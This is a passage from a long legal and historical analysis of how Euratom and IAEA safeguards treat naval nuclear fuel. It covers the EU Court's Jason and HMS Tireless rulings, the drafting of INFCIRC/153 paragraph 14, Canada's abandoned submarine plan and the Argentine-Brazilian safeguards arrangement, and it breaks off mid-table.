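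British judges were the first to rule on the issue. In *Regina (Marchiori and Another) v Environmental Agency* (2001), campaigners challenged licences to dispose of waste from military sites, and the High Court in London held that Euratom dealt only with civil waste. The Commission rejected this reading in a written answer that September. The British government noted the Commission's view but kept its own (Hansard, 2001).

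The Commission then sued Britain over Jason, a 10-kilowatt reactor of the Argonaut type, a teaching design that universities also used. The Ministry of Defence ran it at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996 to train staff and do research for the submarine programme. When the ministry dismantled it, the Commission asked for data on the waste. Britain refused, arguing that the treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy. The Commission replied that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible aim, which had to extend to every source of danger.

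Before the judges decide a case like this, an Advocate General, who is a member of the Court, publishes an opinion, which is not binding but is usually followed. Leendert Geelhoed advised the judges to find against Britain. Nuclear Engineering International reported his opinion that governments had to provide data about military reactors unless disclosure would compromise "the essential interests of national security", and that a training reactor did not meet that test.

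On 12 April 2005, in Case C-61/03, thirteen judges decided the opposite. InforMEA's *Commission of the European Communities, applicant, v. United Kingdom* (2005), a summary of the judgment, gives two reasons. The judges took the preamble's references to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy as a sign that the treaty was non-military. Their main reason was a comparison with the Economic Community treaty, which the same governments signed on the same day. That treaty has clauses that let a state protect its defence interests, and the Euratom Treaty has none. Britain and France had argued that governments would not have given up such protection by implication in a field as sensitive as military nuclear energy. The judges agreed that the only explanation for the missing clauses was that the Euratom Treaty did not apply to military activities at all.

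The Commission argued that the health chapter covered everything, including military activities, because it made no exception for defence, but the Court reasoned that a treaty meant to cover defence would have included a general exception for it.

But Article 84 of the treaty excludes defence materials from safeguards, and Article 24 sets up secrecy gradings for research results whose disclosure could harm a member state's defence interests. If the treaty already left out all military activity, it is hard to see why the Six needed Article 84. The obvious inference is that they excluded defence where they wanted to and covered it elsewhere. A defender of the judgment could answer that the Court found no general rules in the treaty on how a government may protect its defence interests, and that neither article provides them. Article 84 would also still have a use on the Court's reading, because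 it fixes when material stops being civil.

On the text alone, the Commission had the better argument. The history favours the Court, since a French government that had just promised its parliament a free hand is unlikely to have wanted the Commission to review the waste from its weapons plants. The judges added a wider exclusion that the six founding states had not written into the treaty, rather than reading Article 84 more broadly. In later laws, including the AI Act, EU legislators have put the military exclusion in the text.

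Geelhoed's test would have required someone to decide, case by case, whether a given piece of information was a defence secret. The Court's rule avoids this, but it exempted a reactor in a naval college from the waste rule that applied to the same model in a university. The Commission had also started two cases with more at stake. Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003) reported that one concerned the handling of waste from refitting and refuelling submarines at Devonport. In the other, according to Agence Europe (2004), the Commission accused Britain of authorising waste disposal from the weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield without submitting the plans. Both cases relied on the same waste rules, which could hardly apply to submarines or warheads if they did not apply to a reactor for training submarine crews.

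### The submarine at Gibraltar

The British nuclear-powered submarine HMS *Tireless* put into Gibraltar in May 2000 with a leak in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed for a year. According to *TJCE*, Verdú Baeza's (2006) commentary on the resulting court case, the Royal Navy upgraded the berth's safety classification after the submarine had moored, to allow nuclear repairs there. British rules then required a protection zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, where the British plans did not apply.

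After complaints from environmental groups, the Commission brought Case C-65/04. It relied on a 1989 directive requiring governments to tell people in advance what to do in a radiation emergency. Britain argued that the treaty did not cover a military reactor, and that it had met the duty anyway because a public safety plan was available in Gibraltar's public library. Verdú Baeza notes that Gibraltar has no library of that name, and could not find the plan in either of the libraries open to the public.

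The case again went to Geelhoed, who looked for a way to distinguish it from Jason. Data on military waste might be detailed enough for an expert to work out something about the reactor, so a government has a reason to keep them secret. The directive required only general information, such as basic facts about radioactivity and instructions for an emergency. Posting the existing plan to the people of Gibraltar would have been enough, and it is hard to see how that could harm British defence. But Geelhoed concluded that the judges had deliberately chosen a categorical rule a few months earlier, and that a directive cannot go further than the treaty article it is based on. Geelhoed therefore advised the Court to dismiss the case, but regretted that people had not been better informed, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine*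 (2005).

The judges did so on 9 March 2006, relying only on the fact that the source of the nuclear energy was military. They stated that no provision of the treaty applies to military uses, which made clear that the Jason decision was not limited to waste. Over the two cases, an exclusion that had been written only for safeguards was extended to public information on what to do if a reactor leaks.

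The Court added that protecting people from military nuclear hazards remained crucial, and that EU legislators might adopt suitable measures under the general European Community treaty. Verdú Baeza sees this as a safety net, but one with a weakness, because in 1991 the same Court had held that the proper basis for rules on radioactive contamination was Article 31 of the Euratom Treaty, which the judges now found inapplicable. Any new measure would also need the support of the governments in the Council, as Nuclear Engineering International noted after the Jason judgment, and two of those governments ran nuclear fleets.

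One duty still covers military radiation. Governments must monitor the total level of radioactivity in air, water and soil, and Geelhoed observed that these totals inevitably include radioactivity from military sources. The Commission can therefore learn that radioactivity in a harbour has risen, even though no one has to tell it about a nuclear submarine there.

Spain normally intervenes in cases about Gibraltar but did not in this one, while France intervened on Britain's side. Verdú Baeza attributes Spain's absence to the close relations between the two prime ministers when the submarine arrived. As a result, nobody argued in court about Britain's obligations to the people across the border.

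Euratom's safety rules protect people living near civil plants, but not people living near naval berths. In the Temelín case of 2009, landowners in Austria sought an order against a Czech power station about 60 km from their land. The Court ruled that Austrian law could not treat a foreign plant more harshly than an Austrian one. According to Wolf, the Court found that Austria could not justify the difference on health grounds because Euratom's safety rules already protected health.

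### The defence clause now in force

The current safeguards regulation took effect in July 2025 and replaced one from 2005. Britain had left Euratom in 2020, so the defence clause, Article 39, concerns only one country, "the nuclear-weapon Member State", which the regulation defines elsewhere as France. The regulation does not apply to installations in France that have a defence role, or to nuclear materials that France has "assigned to meet defence requirements".

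This wording is looser than the treaty's. Under Article 84, uranium leaves the system when special processing begins, which an inspector could in principle observe as a physical event. But a ministry can assign uranium to defence on paper. The regulation also has an intermediate category for materials and plants "liable to be assigned" to defence, and the Commission and France agree on how far the rules apply to these. In the example above, the 5% uranium could fall into this category while it waits at the enrichment plant. Safeguards on it would then depend on that agreement as well as on the published regulation.

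Article 39 also covers plants that handle both civil and defence material. If a plant handles only defence material for part of the year and only civil material for the rest, its operator must still describe its technical features to the Commission. The same applies to a plant that handles both at once, except that France may withhold details for reasons of national security. In both cases the accounting rules still apply to the civil material. Inspectors must then check that the civil quantities add up, though they may not be allowed to see everything in the plant.

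The regulation contains no defence clause for the other 26 member states, none of which has nuclear weapons. If the Netherlands decided to build a nuclear submarine, the submarine's fuel would probably still fall outside Euratom safeguards, because Article 84 does not distinguish between members with and without nuclear weapons, and a regulation cannot override the treaty. But the Dutch government would have to deal with the IAEA, whose agreement with Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members follows INFCIRC/153, including paragraph 14.

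## How paragraph 14 was drafted and what it says, 1970–1972

The NPT requires safeguards but leaves their content to later agreements with the IAEA. In April 1970, a month after the treaty took effect, the agency's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee to work out what those agreements should contain. Writers on submarines usually call it Committee 22, after its document number. Delegates from about 50 member states met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to Vestergaard's *The History of the Starting Point* (2016). The Board approved the committee's text, INFCIRC/153, in 1971, and the corrected version now in use dates from 1972.

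INFCIRC/153 is a template. Most of its paragraphs begin "The Agreement should provide", and the Board asked the Director General to use it as the basis for negotiating with each non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the IAEA booklet of the text. Only the agreement a state signs is binding. Each of these agreements has a counterpart to paragraph 14, which in Australia's is Article 14.

Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, thought the committee's task was simple in form but complicated in substance. Until then the agency had mostly applied safeguards to particular goods that one state had supplied to another. Now it had to cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those using uranium the country had mined itself, which no supplier had barred from military use.

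Outsiders know the committee's discussions mostly at second hand. Rauf asked the IAEA for the records and in 2022 was still waiting for a reply. The agency's archive did supply documents for Mayhew's *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, a brief from a Vienna research centre. Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013 and was responsible for safeguards law, cites the meeting records by paragraph in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017). The United States also reviewed the negotiations in 1984 but kept the review classified until 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Rauf objects that one member state's review cannot have the authority of the agency's own records.

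### The Director General's premise

The delegates worked from a note by Sigvard Eklund, then Director General. Its premise was that Articles II and III of the NPT, taken together, do not stop states from using material "that has been under Agency safeguards" for military purposes other than explosives. The IAEA (2022) was quoting this note in the sentence about inference that Rauf disputed in 2022, so that sentence is as old as the model agreement. A footnote excluded material that the agency had supplied and any other material that a state had to use only for peaceful purposes.

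Eklund's inference goes beyond the treaty. Articles II and III leave a military reactor lawful and uninspected, but neither mentions taking uranium out of an inspected plant to fuel it. The committee had to devise a procedure for this, and according to Mayhew, naval propulsion was one of the uses that came up.

### The conditions, one by one

Paragraph 14 applies when a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to use safeguarded material in a nuclear activity that does not require safeguards. The word "discretion" leaves the choice to build a submarine with the state. The activity must also be nuclear. Rockwood notes that this excludes armour-piercing shells and tank shielding made of depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, because they use the metal for its density. These uses seem to belong under paragraph 13, which covers non-nuclear uses such as alloys and ceramics and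 allows safeguards to end permanently, whereas under paragraph 14 they lapse only temporarily.

The state must inform the agency of the activity before it withdraws any material. The text sets no minimum notice period, but the state must give two assurances with the notice.

One condition in paragraph 14 protects older promises. The state must make clear that the military use will not conflict with an undertaking, covered by IAEA safeguards, to use the material only peacefully. Suppose a country received uranium for a research reactor through the IAEA in 1965 and joined the NPT in 1972. Its new agreement would normally suspend the safeguards under the old contract to avoid duplicate inspections. But paragraph 24 preserves the old promise not to further any military purpose, so the country could not move this uranium to its navy. A promise that a buyer made directly to a seller, with no IAEA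 agreement behind it, seems to fall outside the clause, so the seller would have to enforce it.

The other assurance is that, while safeguards are off, nobody will use the material to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. The state has already promised this in the NPT. Repeating the promise ties it to a particular stock of uranium but gives inspectors no new way to check it.

The state and the agency must then make an arrangement so that safeguards lapse "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". In the IAEA text, the arrangement must identify, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances of the lapse. For example, it could give a pair of dates or specify the loading of fuel into the reactor. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

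In the meantime the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country. The text does not specify whether the state must report regularly or only when the figures change. Rockwood thinks the reports should be detailed enough for the agency to keep a running balance, which inspectors could check once the fuel comes back.

Reports of that quality could conflict with military secrecy, because a reactor consumes roughly 1.2 grams of U-235 for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. If a navy reported 500 kg of U-235 in a new core and 400 kg some years later, anyone could calculate that the reactor had produced about 83,000 megawatt-days, which is some 550 days at full power for a 150-megawatt reactor. Philippe (2014), in *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, argues that the amount of U-235 in a fresh core need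 not be secret, since it sets only an upper limit on the core's life and reveals nothing about the submarine's tactical performance. This is convincing for the first report, but later reports would disclose how much the reactor had been used.

The state must also report exports of the unsafeguarded material, but paragraph 14 does not restrict them. Rockwood worries that material could be "lost to safeguards" this way. A government might sell a submarine with its core to a state outside the NPT, or send spent fuel to a nuclear-weapon state, where the agency inspects only what that state has offered. She recommends that the arrangement commit the exporter to transfer the material only where safeguards will apply.

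Under the last part, paragraph 14(c), each arrangement needs the agency's agreement, which it must give "as promptly as possible". The agreement may relate only to timing, procedure, reporting "etc.", and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity" or relate to how the state uses the material in it. At civil plants, the model agreement lets inspectors examine sensitive design information on the state's premises so that the drawings never leave the country, but the agency has no right to do even this for a military activity.

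Carlson (2021), in *Can Verification Measures Apply to Nuclear Material in Non-Proscribed Military Use*, a supplement to the paper on the naval "loophole", argues that this clause allows more verification than its wording suggests. Paragraph 14 suspends only "the safeguards provided for in the Agreement", so a state can still ask for other checks in their place, as the Statute allows. The word "etc." also leaves the list of subjects open, and the agency's standard agreement, drawn up from the model, has "inter alia" in the same place. Carlson's argument shows that inspectors may look at naval fuel if the government agrees, but not that the government must agree. A government that wants to offer the minimum can point to the words about classified knowledge.

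### How the Board's approval disappeared

Eklund's draft would have required the Board of Governors to approve each arrangement, but the delegates removed this requirement. Mayhew gives two reasons. Delegates wanted a state to get its arrangement quickly because the NPT does not prohibit military reactors. This explains the phrase "as promptly as possible" and the short list of subjects. Some also argued that no member state should be able to block an arrangement because it objected to the nature of the use. Mayhew concludes that the Director General may consult the Board but does not have to.

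Philippe, by contrast, writes that any arrangement "would be submitted to the IAEA Board of Governors for approval". That reading is hard to defend, given what the committee deleted. But the two reasons for the deletion do not justify excluding the Board altogether, because both start from the fact that the use is lawful. A government could accept the submarine but object that the reporting rules are too weak, and the ban on approving "the military activity" does not cover that objection.

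Rockwood sets out two positions that the final text allows. The first treats a paragraph 14 arrangement like the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annexes in which a state and the Secretariat settle the details of inspection. The Board does not approve these, and the agency normally keeps them confidential. The second rejects the comparison because Subsidiary Arrangements only fill in details within limits the Board has already approved, while a paragraph 14 arrangement decides how long and in what circumstances safeguards stop. The second position seems stronger, since the gap in safeguards would differ for each submarine programme and the Board has approved none of these gaps in advance. Rockwood considers the question somewhat moot after 1978, when the Director General told Australia that any arrangement must go to the Board for "appropriate action", though governments now dispute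 what that action may be.

Carlson says the Board should refuse an arrangement if the agency can show that its terms are inadequate. But the delegates had removed the power to refuse from the draft, at least in its general form.

Other paragraphs of the model agreement give the Board a role whatever the answer. A state may ask it to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement. If a dispute remains, either side may take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, so a government would have recourse if the Secretariat rejected its terms. If a government instead moved safeguarded uranium to its navy without any arrangement, the Board could find that the agency was unable to verify that nothing had been diverted. The Board could then report the matter to the UN Security Council, and the government could not take the finding to arbitration.

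### What the delegates agreed and left out of the text

The exemption applies only while the material is in the military activity, so its scope depends on when that activity starts. According to Rockwood, the delegates agreed that transport, storage and processes that merely change the material's chemical or isotopic composition, such as enrichment and reprocessing, are not intrinsically military. A state therefore could not claim the exemption for an enrichment plant on the ground that all its uranium was for submarines. The delegates' agreement is not in INFCIRC/153. Rockwood cites the record numbered 76 for it, so it came towards the end of the committee's 82 meetings.

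The agreement is the most important part of the drafting history, because enrichment is the step in a naval programme closest to a bomb programme. A secret military enrichment plant would be much more useful to a bomb-maker than a submarine reactor. The Secretariat still held to the agreement in August 1987, when it told Rauf that enrichment and reprocessing for a permitted military use "would therefore be subject to safeguards".

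The table follows the fuel of a state that makes its own.

| Stage | Do safeguards apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and ore processing | No | Paragraph 33 |
| Purified uranium leaves the plant where it was made | Yes, from this point | Paragraph 34(c) |
| Enrichment | Yes | Unwritten agreement |
| Manufacture of fuel elements | Unclear | Neither the text nor the unwritten agreement, as Rockwood reports it, names this stage |
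| Transport and storage of the finished fuel | Yes | Unwritten agreement |
| Use in the submarine's reactor | No, once the state has an arrangement | Paragraph 14(b) |
| Transport, storage and reprocessing of spent fuel | Yes | Unwritten agreement and paragraph 14(b) |

Fuel manufacture is hard to classify. Carlson lists it with enrichment among the processes that must remain under full safeguards. On Rockwood's account of the records, part of it clearly belongs there, because turning uranium gas into metal or oxide changes the uranium's chemical composition. Shaping the metal and sealing it in cladding do not obviously change it. Military secrecy also becomes a serious problem at this stage because, as Philippe notes, the fuel's shape, cladding and materials may reveal something about the submarine's performance. A government could argue that the exemption starts partway through manufacture.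 Euratom's defence exclusion starts at about the same point, when special processing begins.

The unwritten agreement is stricter than Euratom law once a submarine's service ends, since Euratom law exempts spent fuel in a naval store. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, storage counts as peaceful even for fuel that has left safeguards under paragraph 14, so inspectors should be able to return once the fuel is out of the reactor.

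### Uranium that goes straight to the navy

A government might try to avoid paragraph 14. Because safeguards cover only peaceful activities, it could assign uranium to its navy from the start, or buy finished fuel from an ally's navy, and claim that the material had never been in a peaceful activity. It would then have nothing to withdraw from safeguards and no arrangement to negotiate.

Rockwood answers with paragraph 34, which sets where safeguards begin. Material at an early stage, such as yellowcake, the powder that comes from uranium mills, is not yet under full safeguards. A state must still report its imports, and its exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, unless the material is for "specifically non-nuclear purposes". Driving a submarine is a nuclear purpose, so yellowcake for naval fuel is not exempt from reporting. Under paragraph 34(c), uranium "shall become subject to the other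 safeguards procedures" once it is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. The same happens when a state imports such uranium or anything from a later stage, which would include enriched uranium and finished fuel.

Paragraph 34(c) contains no exception for military uses. Rockwood argues that nuclear material therefore enters safeguards when it is produced or imported, whatever the state intends to do with it, and that the state must use paragraph 14 to take it out again. The neighbouring sub-paragraphs support this reading because they make an exception for non-nuclear purposes, so the drafters knew how to write an exception based on purpose and did not write one into 34(c).

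The committee's records support the same conclusion. The delegates agreed that a state should consult the agency about any permitted military use of nuclear material, "whether or not the material was initially under safeguards". They also changed the Secretariat's draft of paragraph 14 to prevent the misreading that material would escape safeguards if a state assigned it to a military activity at the moment of production. A government that tried this would be relying on an interpretation that the drafters tried to rule out.

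The main difficulty for Rockwood is Article III.1 of the NPT, which requires safeguards only on material in peaceful activities. The safeguards agreements exist to fulfil that article. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since May 1974, quotes it in the preamble. Paragraph 34 is also in Part II of the model agreement, whose stated purpose is to set out procedures for carrying out Part I, and the basic undertaking in Part I is limited to peaceful activities. A procedural clause would not normally expand the duty it implements. On this view, "any nuclear material" in paragraph 34(c) means any material that Part I already covers, which excludes uranium reserved for the navy.

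Rockwood replies, again cautiously, that "it may be argued" that states have bound themselves to more than the treaty requires, "notwithstanding Article III.1". This is legally possible, because the article sets a minimum and does not stop a state from accepting wider safeguards in a separate agreement. But a state would expect such a commitment to be stated clearly at the front of the agreement, rather than in paragraph 34(c).

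The unwritten agreement about enrichment supports a better reply, at least for a state that makes its own fuel. If enrichment, transport and storage are never military in themselves, uranium that goes through them has been in a peaceful activity, whatever its owner had planned. Rockwood's conclusion then follows without enlarging the treaty, because Article III.1 covers the uranium directly and paragraph 34(c) only confirms when coverage begins.

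The conclusion is harder to support for imported fuel, because a state that buys a complete submarine, with the fuel sealed in the reactor, may never enrich, store or transport that fuel as a separate item. The conclusion then rests on the import rule in paragraph 34(c) and on the delegates' statement that paragraph 14 should also apply to material that had "never been placed under safeguards". The case is still respectable, and Carlson reaches the same result from the purpose of the NPT, but a buyer's lawyers would have some arguments against it.

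Even if Rockwood is entirely right and the state has to notify the agency and negotiate, paragraph 14 still lets it withdraw the fuel from safeguards. The agency must agree to the terms promptly and without judging the submarine itself.

### Terms without a definition

The model does not define "non-proscribed military activity" or "peaceful nuclear activity", and it does not fix the point at which fuel leaves safeguards. Paragraph 14 does not mention the Board.

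In its 1987 letter to Rauf, the Secretariat wrote that, to its knowledge, "non-proscribed military activity" had no formal definition. It understood that the drafters had regarded naval propulsion as the most likely use and had "favoured a narrow construction" of the term. But the term itself is broad enough to cover an army reactor powering a remote radar station, which would be nuclear, military and non-explosive, and nothing in paragraph 14 excludes such a reactor. If a state relied on the text to claim the exemption for one, the agency would have to cite the drafters' preference to object.

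The only guide to the meaning of "peaceful nuclear activity" is the delegates' unwritten list, which names some activities that are not military and leaves the rest open, so the point of withdrawal is uncertain. Rockwood adds that, in practice, the agency may be unable to tell where in the later stages of the fuel's life the military activity begins, because it has no right to classified information. It would have to rely on the state's description of a place that inspectors could not enter.

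The VCDNP (2022), the Vienna centre that published Mayhew's brief, notes that the Statute, the NPT and INFCIRC/153 use different terms because they date from different years, which has led to disputes over what some provisions mean. It uses the American review of the negotiations as an important guide. This is normal practice, since international law allows the use of a treaty's drafting history where its wording is ambiguous.

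Rauf doubts that the model has the necessary standing. He could find no final document from an NPT review conference that formally endorsed INFCIRC/153 as the way to fulfil Article III.1, though he was ready to be corrected. If there is none, he argues, nobody can claim that the NPT's members accepted the exemption in paragraph 14. But every state that concluded an agreement on the model accepted the exemption for itself, and the IAEA accepted it as the other party. Rauf's objection is stronger against the unwritten limits, because the agreements bind around 180 states and only about 50 had delegates on the committee. A government that was absent could answer that it agreed only to the text, not to the minutes.

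## Canada, Argentina and Brazil test the exemption, 1978–1994

On 30 March 1978 the Australian government, which had tightened its terms for selling uranium the year before, wrote to IAEA Director General Sigvard Eklund about paragraph 14, which no state had yet used. *Crashing Nuclear Submarines Through IAEA Safeguards* (Rauf 2022) quotes the letter as saying that a state would have to "seek the approval" of the Board of Governors before using nuclear material outside safeguards. In Australia's view, a state that skipped the procedure would be in breach of its safeguards agreement, and this would be reported to the Board.

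Eklund replied on 17 April that no NPT party had used the exemption, so the Board had not needed to interpret it or work out detailed procedures. But in the Secretariat's view four things would have to go to the Board: any use of the exemption the Secretariat learned of, any notice from a state, any arrangement and any breach. Rockwood quotes Eklund as saying it would then be for the Board "in each case to take the appropriate action". In July Eklund circulated both letters to the Board as document GOV/INF/347.

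Australia had written of approval, but Eklund replied with the vaguer phrase "appropriate action", which could mean approving an arrangement, rejecting it, asking for better terms or simply taking note. The phrase is no clearer in Australia's safeguards agreement, IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Australia and the Agency* (1974), where Article 9 uses it for what the Board may do if the government keeps rejecting inspectors. When the drafters wanted to give the Board a particular power, they described it. Article 18 lets the Board call on Australia to take urgent steps without delay, and Article 19 lets it report that it cannot rule out diversion. Eklund's phrase gives the Board a role in the procedure but does not define its power.

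It is also unclear when the Board would see an arrangement. Eklund wrote of arrangements "made" under paragraph 14, which suggests that the Board might see the terms only after the Secretariat had negotiated them. Since notices must also go to the Board, its members would at least know that a negotiation was coming. The reply was only the Secretariat's view, given in a letter to one member state. Rockwood would like the agency to confirm that the Board must approve each arrangement, which would be unnecessary if the letters had settled the point.

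### Canada's submarines

In June 1987 Canada announced it would acquire 10 to 12 nuclear-powered attack submarines to replace its ageing diesel boats and patrol its Arctic waters. France offered its Rubis/Améthyste class and Britain its Trafalgar class, while the United States quietly opposed the plan, according to Moltz.

The French boats ran on LEU, while by Rauf's estimate a Trafalgar would have needed perhaps 200 kg or more of uranium enriched to between 93% and 97%. At 93%, each Trafalgar would have held about seven significant quantities of U-235, and the fleet some two tonnes of weapons-grade uranium. Paragraph 14 treats both fuels alike, so Canada could have invoked it for either. But Canada could not have made a bomb from a French core without secretly enriching the uranium further.

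Britain's reactors descended from an American design, so a British sale needed the consent of the US Congress. Washington would also have classified the reactor design and fuel at the highest level and forbidden Canada to share the details with anyone, including the IAEA. Rauf writes that the ban would have covered the fresh fuel, the spent fuel and the amount of uranium the reactor had burned. The supply contract would therefore have forbidden Canada to report the quantity and composition of the fuel, which its safeguards agreement would have required it to do.

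According to Desjardins and Rauf (1988), much of the Canadian public debate was about how the submarines would fit Canada's NATO commitments, whether they would help assert sovereignty in the Arctic, and whether the country could afford them. Their study, *Opening Pandora's box*, examined the safeguards system and warned that nuclear-powered submarines would spread to other non-nuclear-weapon states. Few people suspected Canada of wanting a bomb, so the warning was mainly about precedent. Once a government with a good reputation had taken weapons-grade uranium out of safeguards, the agency would find it hard to refuse the next government. Rauf adds that the secrecy terms would have permanently limited what inspectors knew about Canada itself, because they could not have measured the spent fuel even after thirty years.

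### Where the uranium would leave safeguards

Canada had uranium but no enrichment plant. It planned to send a nuclear-weapon state uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use because it turns to gas at a low temperature. That state would enrich the uranium, make it into fuel elements, build these into a reactor and send the reactor back. Any reprocessing of the spent fuel would also take place in a nuclear-weapon state. In one version that Rauf describes, the United States would enrich the uranium and make the fuel, and Britain would put it into the submarines.

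Canadian uranium had the advantage that no foreign seller had attached a peaceful-use condition to it. But using it raised the question of when, between leaving Canada and returning, it should stop counting as safeguarded material. Making a 200 kg core of uranium enriched to 93% takes about 45 tonnes of natural uranium if the waste contains 0.3% U-235. The uranium would leave Canada as 45 tonnes that could not be used in a bomb without enrichment, and return as 200 kg that could be used in several.

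| | Early withdrawal | Late withdrawal | Direct military transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Canada uses paragraph 14 | Before the hexafluoride leaves Canada | When the finished fuel or reactor arrives | Never |
| What the IAEA's accounts show at that point | About 45 tonnes of natural uranium | About 200 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Nothing about the core |
| Is there an arrangement with the IAEA? | Yes | Yes | No |
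| The Secretariat's opinion | Acceptable as a fallback | Preferred | Undesirable in policy and law |

Canada identified early withdrawal as an option. Rockwood recounts that the Secretariat objected that paragraph 14 was meant to keep the period outside safeguards as short as possible, and early withdrawal would lengthen it by the time the uranium spent in enrichment and manufacture. It would also have exempted enrichment, which the drafters had agreed was not military in itself.

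For Canada the objection was partly theoretical, because the enrichment would have happened in a nuclear-weapon state, where inspectors would not have seen it under either plan. Late withdrawal would have helped when the reactor arrived. Canada would have notified the agency beforehand, entered the fuel in its inventory and only then withdrawn it, so the agency could have compared the amount that went into the submarine with the amount that came out decades later. After early withdrawal, the agency's last firm figure would have been the 45 tonnes, which could equally well have become 940 kg of uranium enriched to 20%.

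That uncertainty would have suited a government under American secrecy rules. The weight of a natural uranium shipment reveals nothing about a reactor, but Washington wanted to hide the weight and enrichment of a finished core. This probably explains much of the appeal of early withdrawal, although neither Rockwood nor Rauf gives it as Canada's motive. Early withdrawal would not have solved the problem entirely, because Paragraph 14 requires a state to report the composition of unsafeguarded material in the country, which would include the core as soon as it arrived. Rauf reports that Canada proposed to give the agency no information relevant to safeguards "from beginning to end", and it is hard to read the text as allowing this.

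The form in which the uranium left Canada would also have mattered, because hexafluoride is already under full safeguards and yellowcake is not. Discussing the same choice for Australia, Rauf concludes that a government shipping yellowcake to a nuclear-weapon state would not need to invoke paragraph 14 on export, since there would be nothing yet to withdraw from safeguards. The dispute would then be over whether the import rule in paragraph 34(c) covers the core when it returns.

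Canada was also considering a direct arrangement between its armed forces and the supplier's that would not use paragraph 14. This would have relied on the claim that fuel passing from one navy to another never enters a peaceful activity. Eklund's successor, Hans Blix, thought the idea undesirable on legal and policy grounds. Nobody outside the two governments would have known how much weapons-grade uranium the supplier had transferred, or whether it was more than the submarines needed.

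The possibility that Canada could bypass paragraph 14 improved its bargaining position. The Secretariat decided to offer its preferred plan together with the early withdrawal it had just criticised, because it judged a poor arrangement better than none. A state that could plausibly claim not to need the exemption could thus bargain for a more generous version of it. The agency's position would have been stronger if INFCIRC/153 had stated outright that imported naval fuel must pass through paragraph 14.

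In 1988 the Soviet Union leased India, a state outside the NPT, a nuclear-powered submarine and its highly enriched fuel for three years. According to Moltz, Moscow stipulated that India could not refuel the boat and had to return it intact. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so paragraph 14 did not apply and only the Soviet terms controlled the fuel. Those terms gave other countries no way to check that the uranium had been returned.

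### How the plan ended

Officials from Canada's foreign ministry, defence ministry and nuclear regulator held several rounds of closed talks with the IAEA. Rauf partly blames the agency for the difficulty, because its safeguards then followed a "mechanistic" routine and its staff struggled with the details of naval reactors and military secrecy. That may be so, but a supplier's flat ban on sharing information would have stopped more flexible officials too.

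The talks never reached a decision because the submarines lost support at home. According to GlobalSecurity.org's *1987 - Submarine Acquisition Project*, half of Canadians backed the purchase in June 1987 and 37% opposed it. Opposition rose to 60% a little over a year later and to 71% by 1989, when most people thought a Soviet attack highly unlikely. The government cut its order to five or six boats, but even those seemed too expensive, and it cancelled the project in May 1989. Rockwood's summary dates the end to 1990.

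Accounts differ on how much non-proliferation concerns contributed to the cancellation. Moltz and Rauf attribute it to cost. GlobalSecurity.org also cites strong opposition within Canada from people who thought the purchase contradicted the country's non-proliferation policy. Trevor Findlay, a non-proliferation specialist quoted in Ceasefire.ca's *canada china and submarines*, lists strategic, political, financial, logistical and non-proliferation obstacles together. None of them reports that the IAEA turned Canada down. Moltz thinks the near-purchase set a dangerous precedent, but it was a weak one, because the agency and Canada never agreed on when the fuel would be withdrawn from safeguards. The episode left on record the Secretariat's preference for withdrawing fuel as late as possible, and evidence that it would accept earlier withdrawal.

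### Argentina and Brazil call propulsion peaceful

Unlike Canada, Argentina and Brazil were still outside the NPT in the 1980s, and each had watched the other's nuclear programme uneasily. Their governments moved towards cooperation in a series of joint declarations, which Nuclear Engineering International lists. The one signed at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990 set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material, began inspections of each other's plants and opened talks with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement.

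Argentina and Brazil signed a binding treaty, the *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*, at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. It created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), and bound both countries to use nuclear material and plants under their control "exclusively for peaceful purposes". On its face, that wording bans all military use, which is stricter than the NPT and close to the IAEA's Statute.

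Both countries also wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered submarines, which such a promise would normally rule out. They did so with a single clause, quoted by Rockwood, under which nothing in the treaty would limit the right to use nuclear energy to propel any type of vehicle, including submarines, "since propulsion is a peaceful application of nuclear energy". This definition allowed nuclear-powered warships without changing the pledge's strict wording.

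Guidelines annexed to the treaty suspend ABACC's inspections, its access to operating records and the usual notices and reports while nuclear material is used for propulsion. ABACC records only the total quantity and composition of the material and any transfer of it abroad, which is roughly what the IAEA receives under paragraph 14. In practice, the two governments classed a submarine reactor as peaceful so that they could have one, but shielded it from inspection as if it were military.

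### Article 13 beside paragraph 14

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA are the parties to the joint agreement. The IAEA Board approved it on 7 December 1991, the parties signed it on 13 December, and it entered into force on 4 March 1994. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) largely follows INFCIRC/153, but the two states asked for changes to make it consistent with the agreement they had signed at Guadalajara.

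Article 1 of an NPT safeguards agreement covers nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". The Argentine–Brazilian version omits "peaceful" and covers "all nuclear activities". Article 13 of the Argentine–Brazilian agreement replaces paragraph 14. The table compares it with Article 14 of Australia's agreement, which is a signed version of paragraph 14.

| Point | Australia's Article 14 | Argentina and Brazil's Article 13 | Difference |
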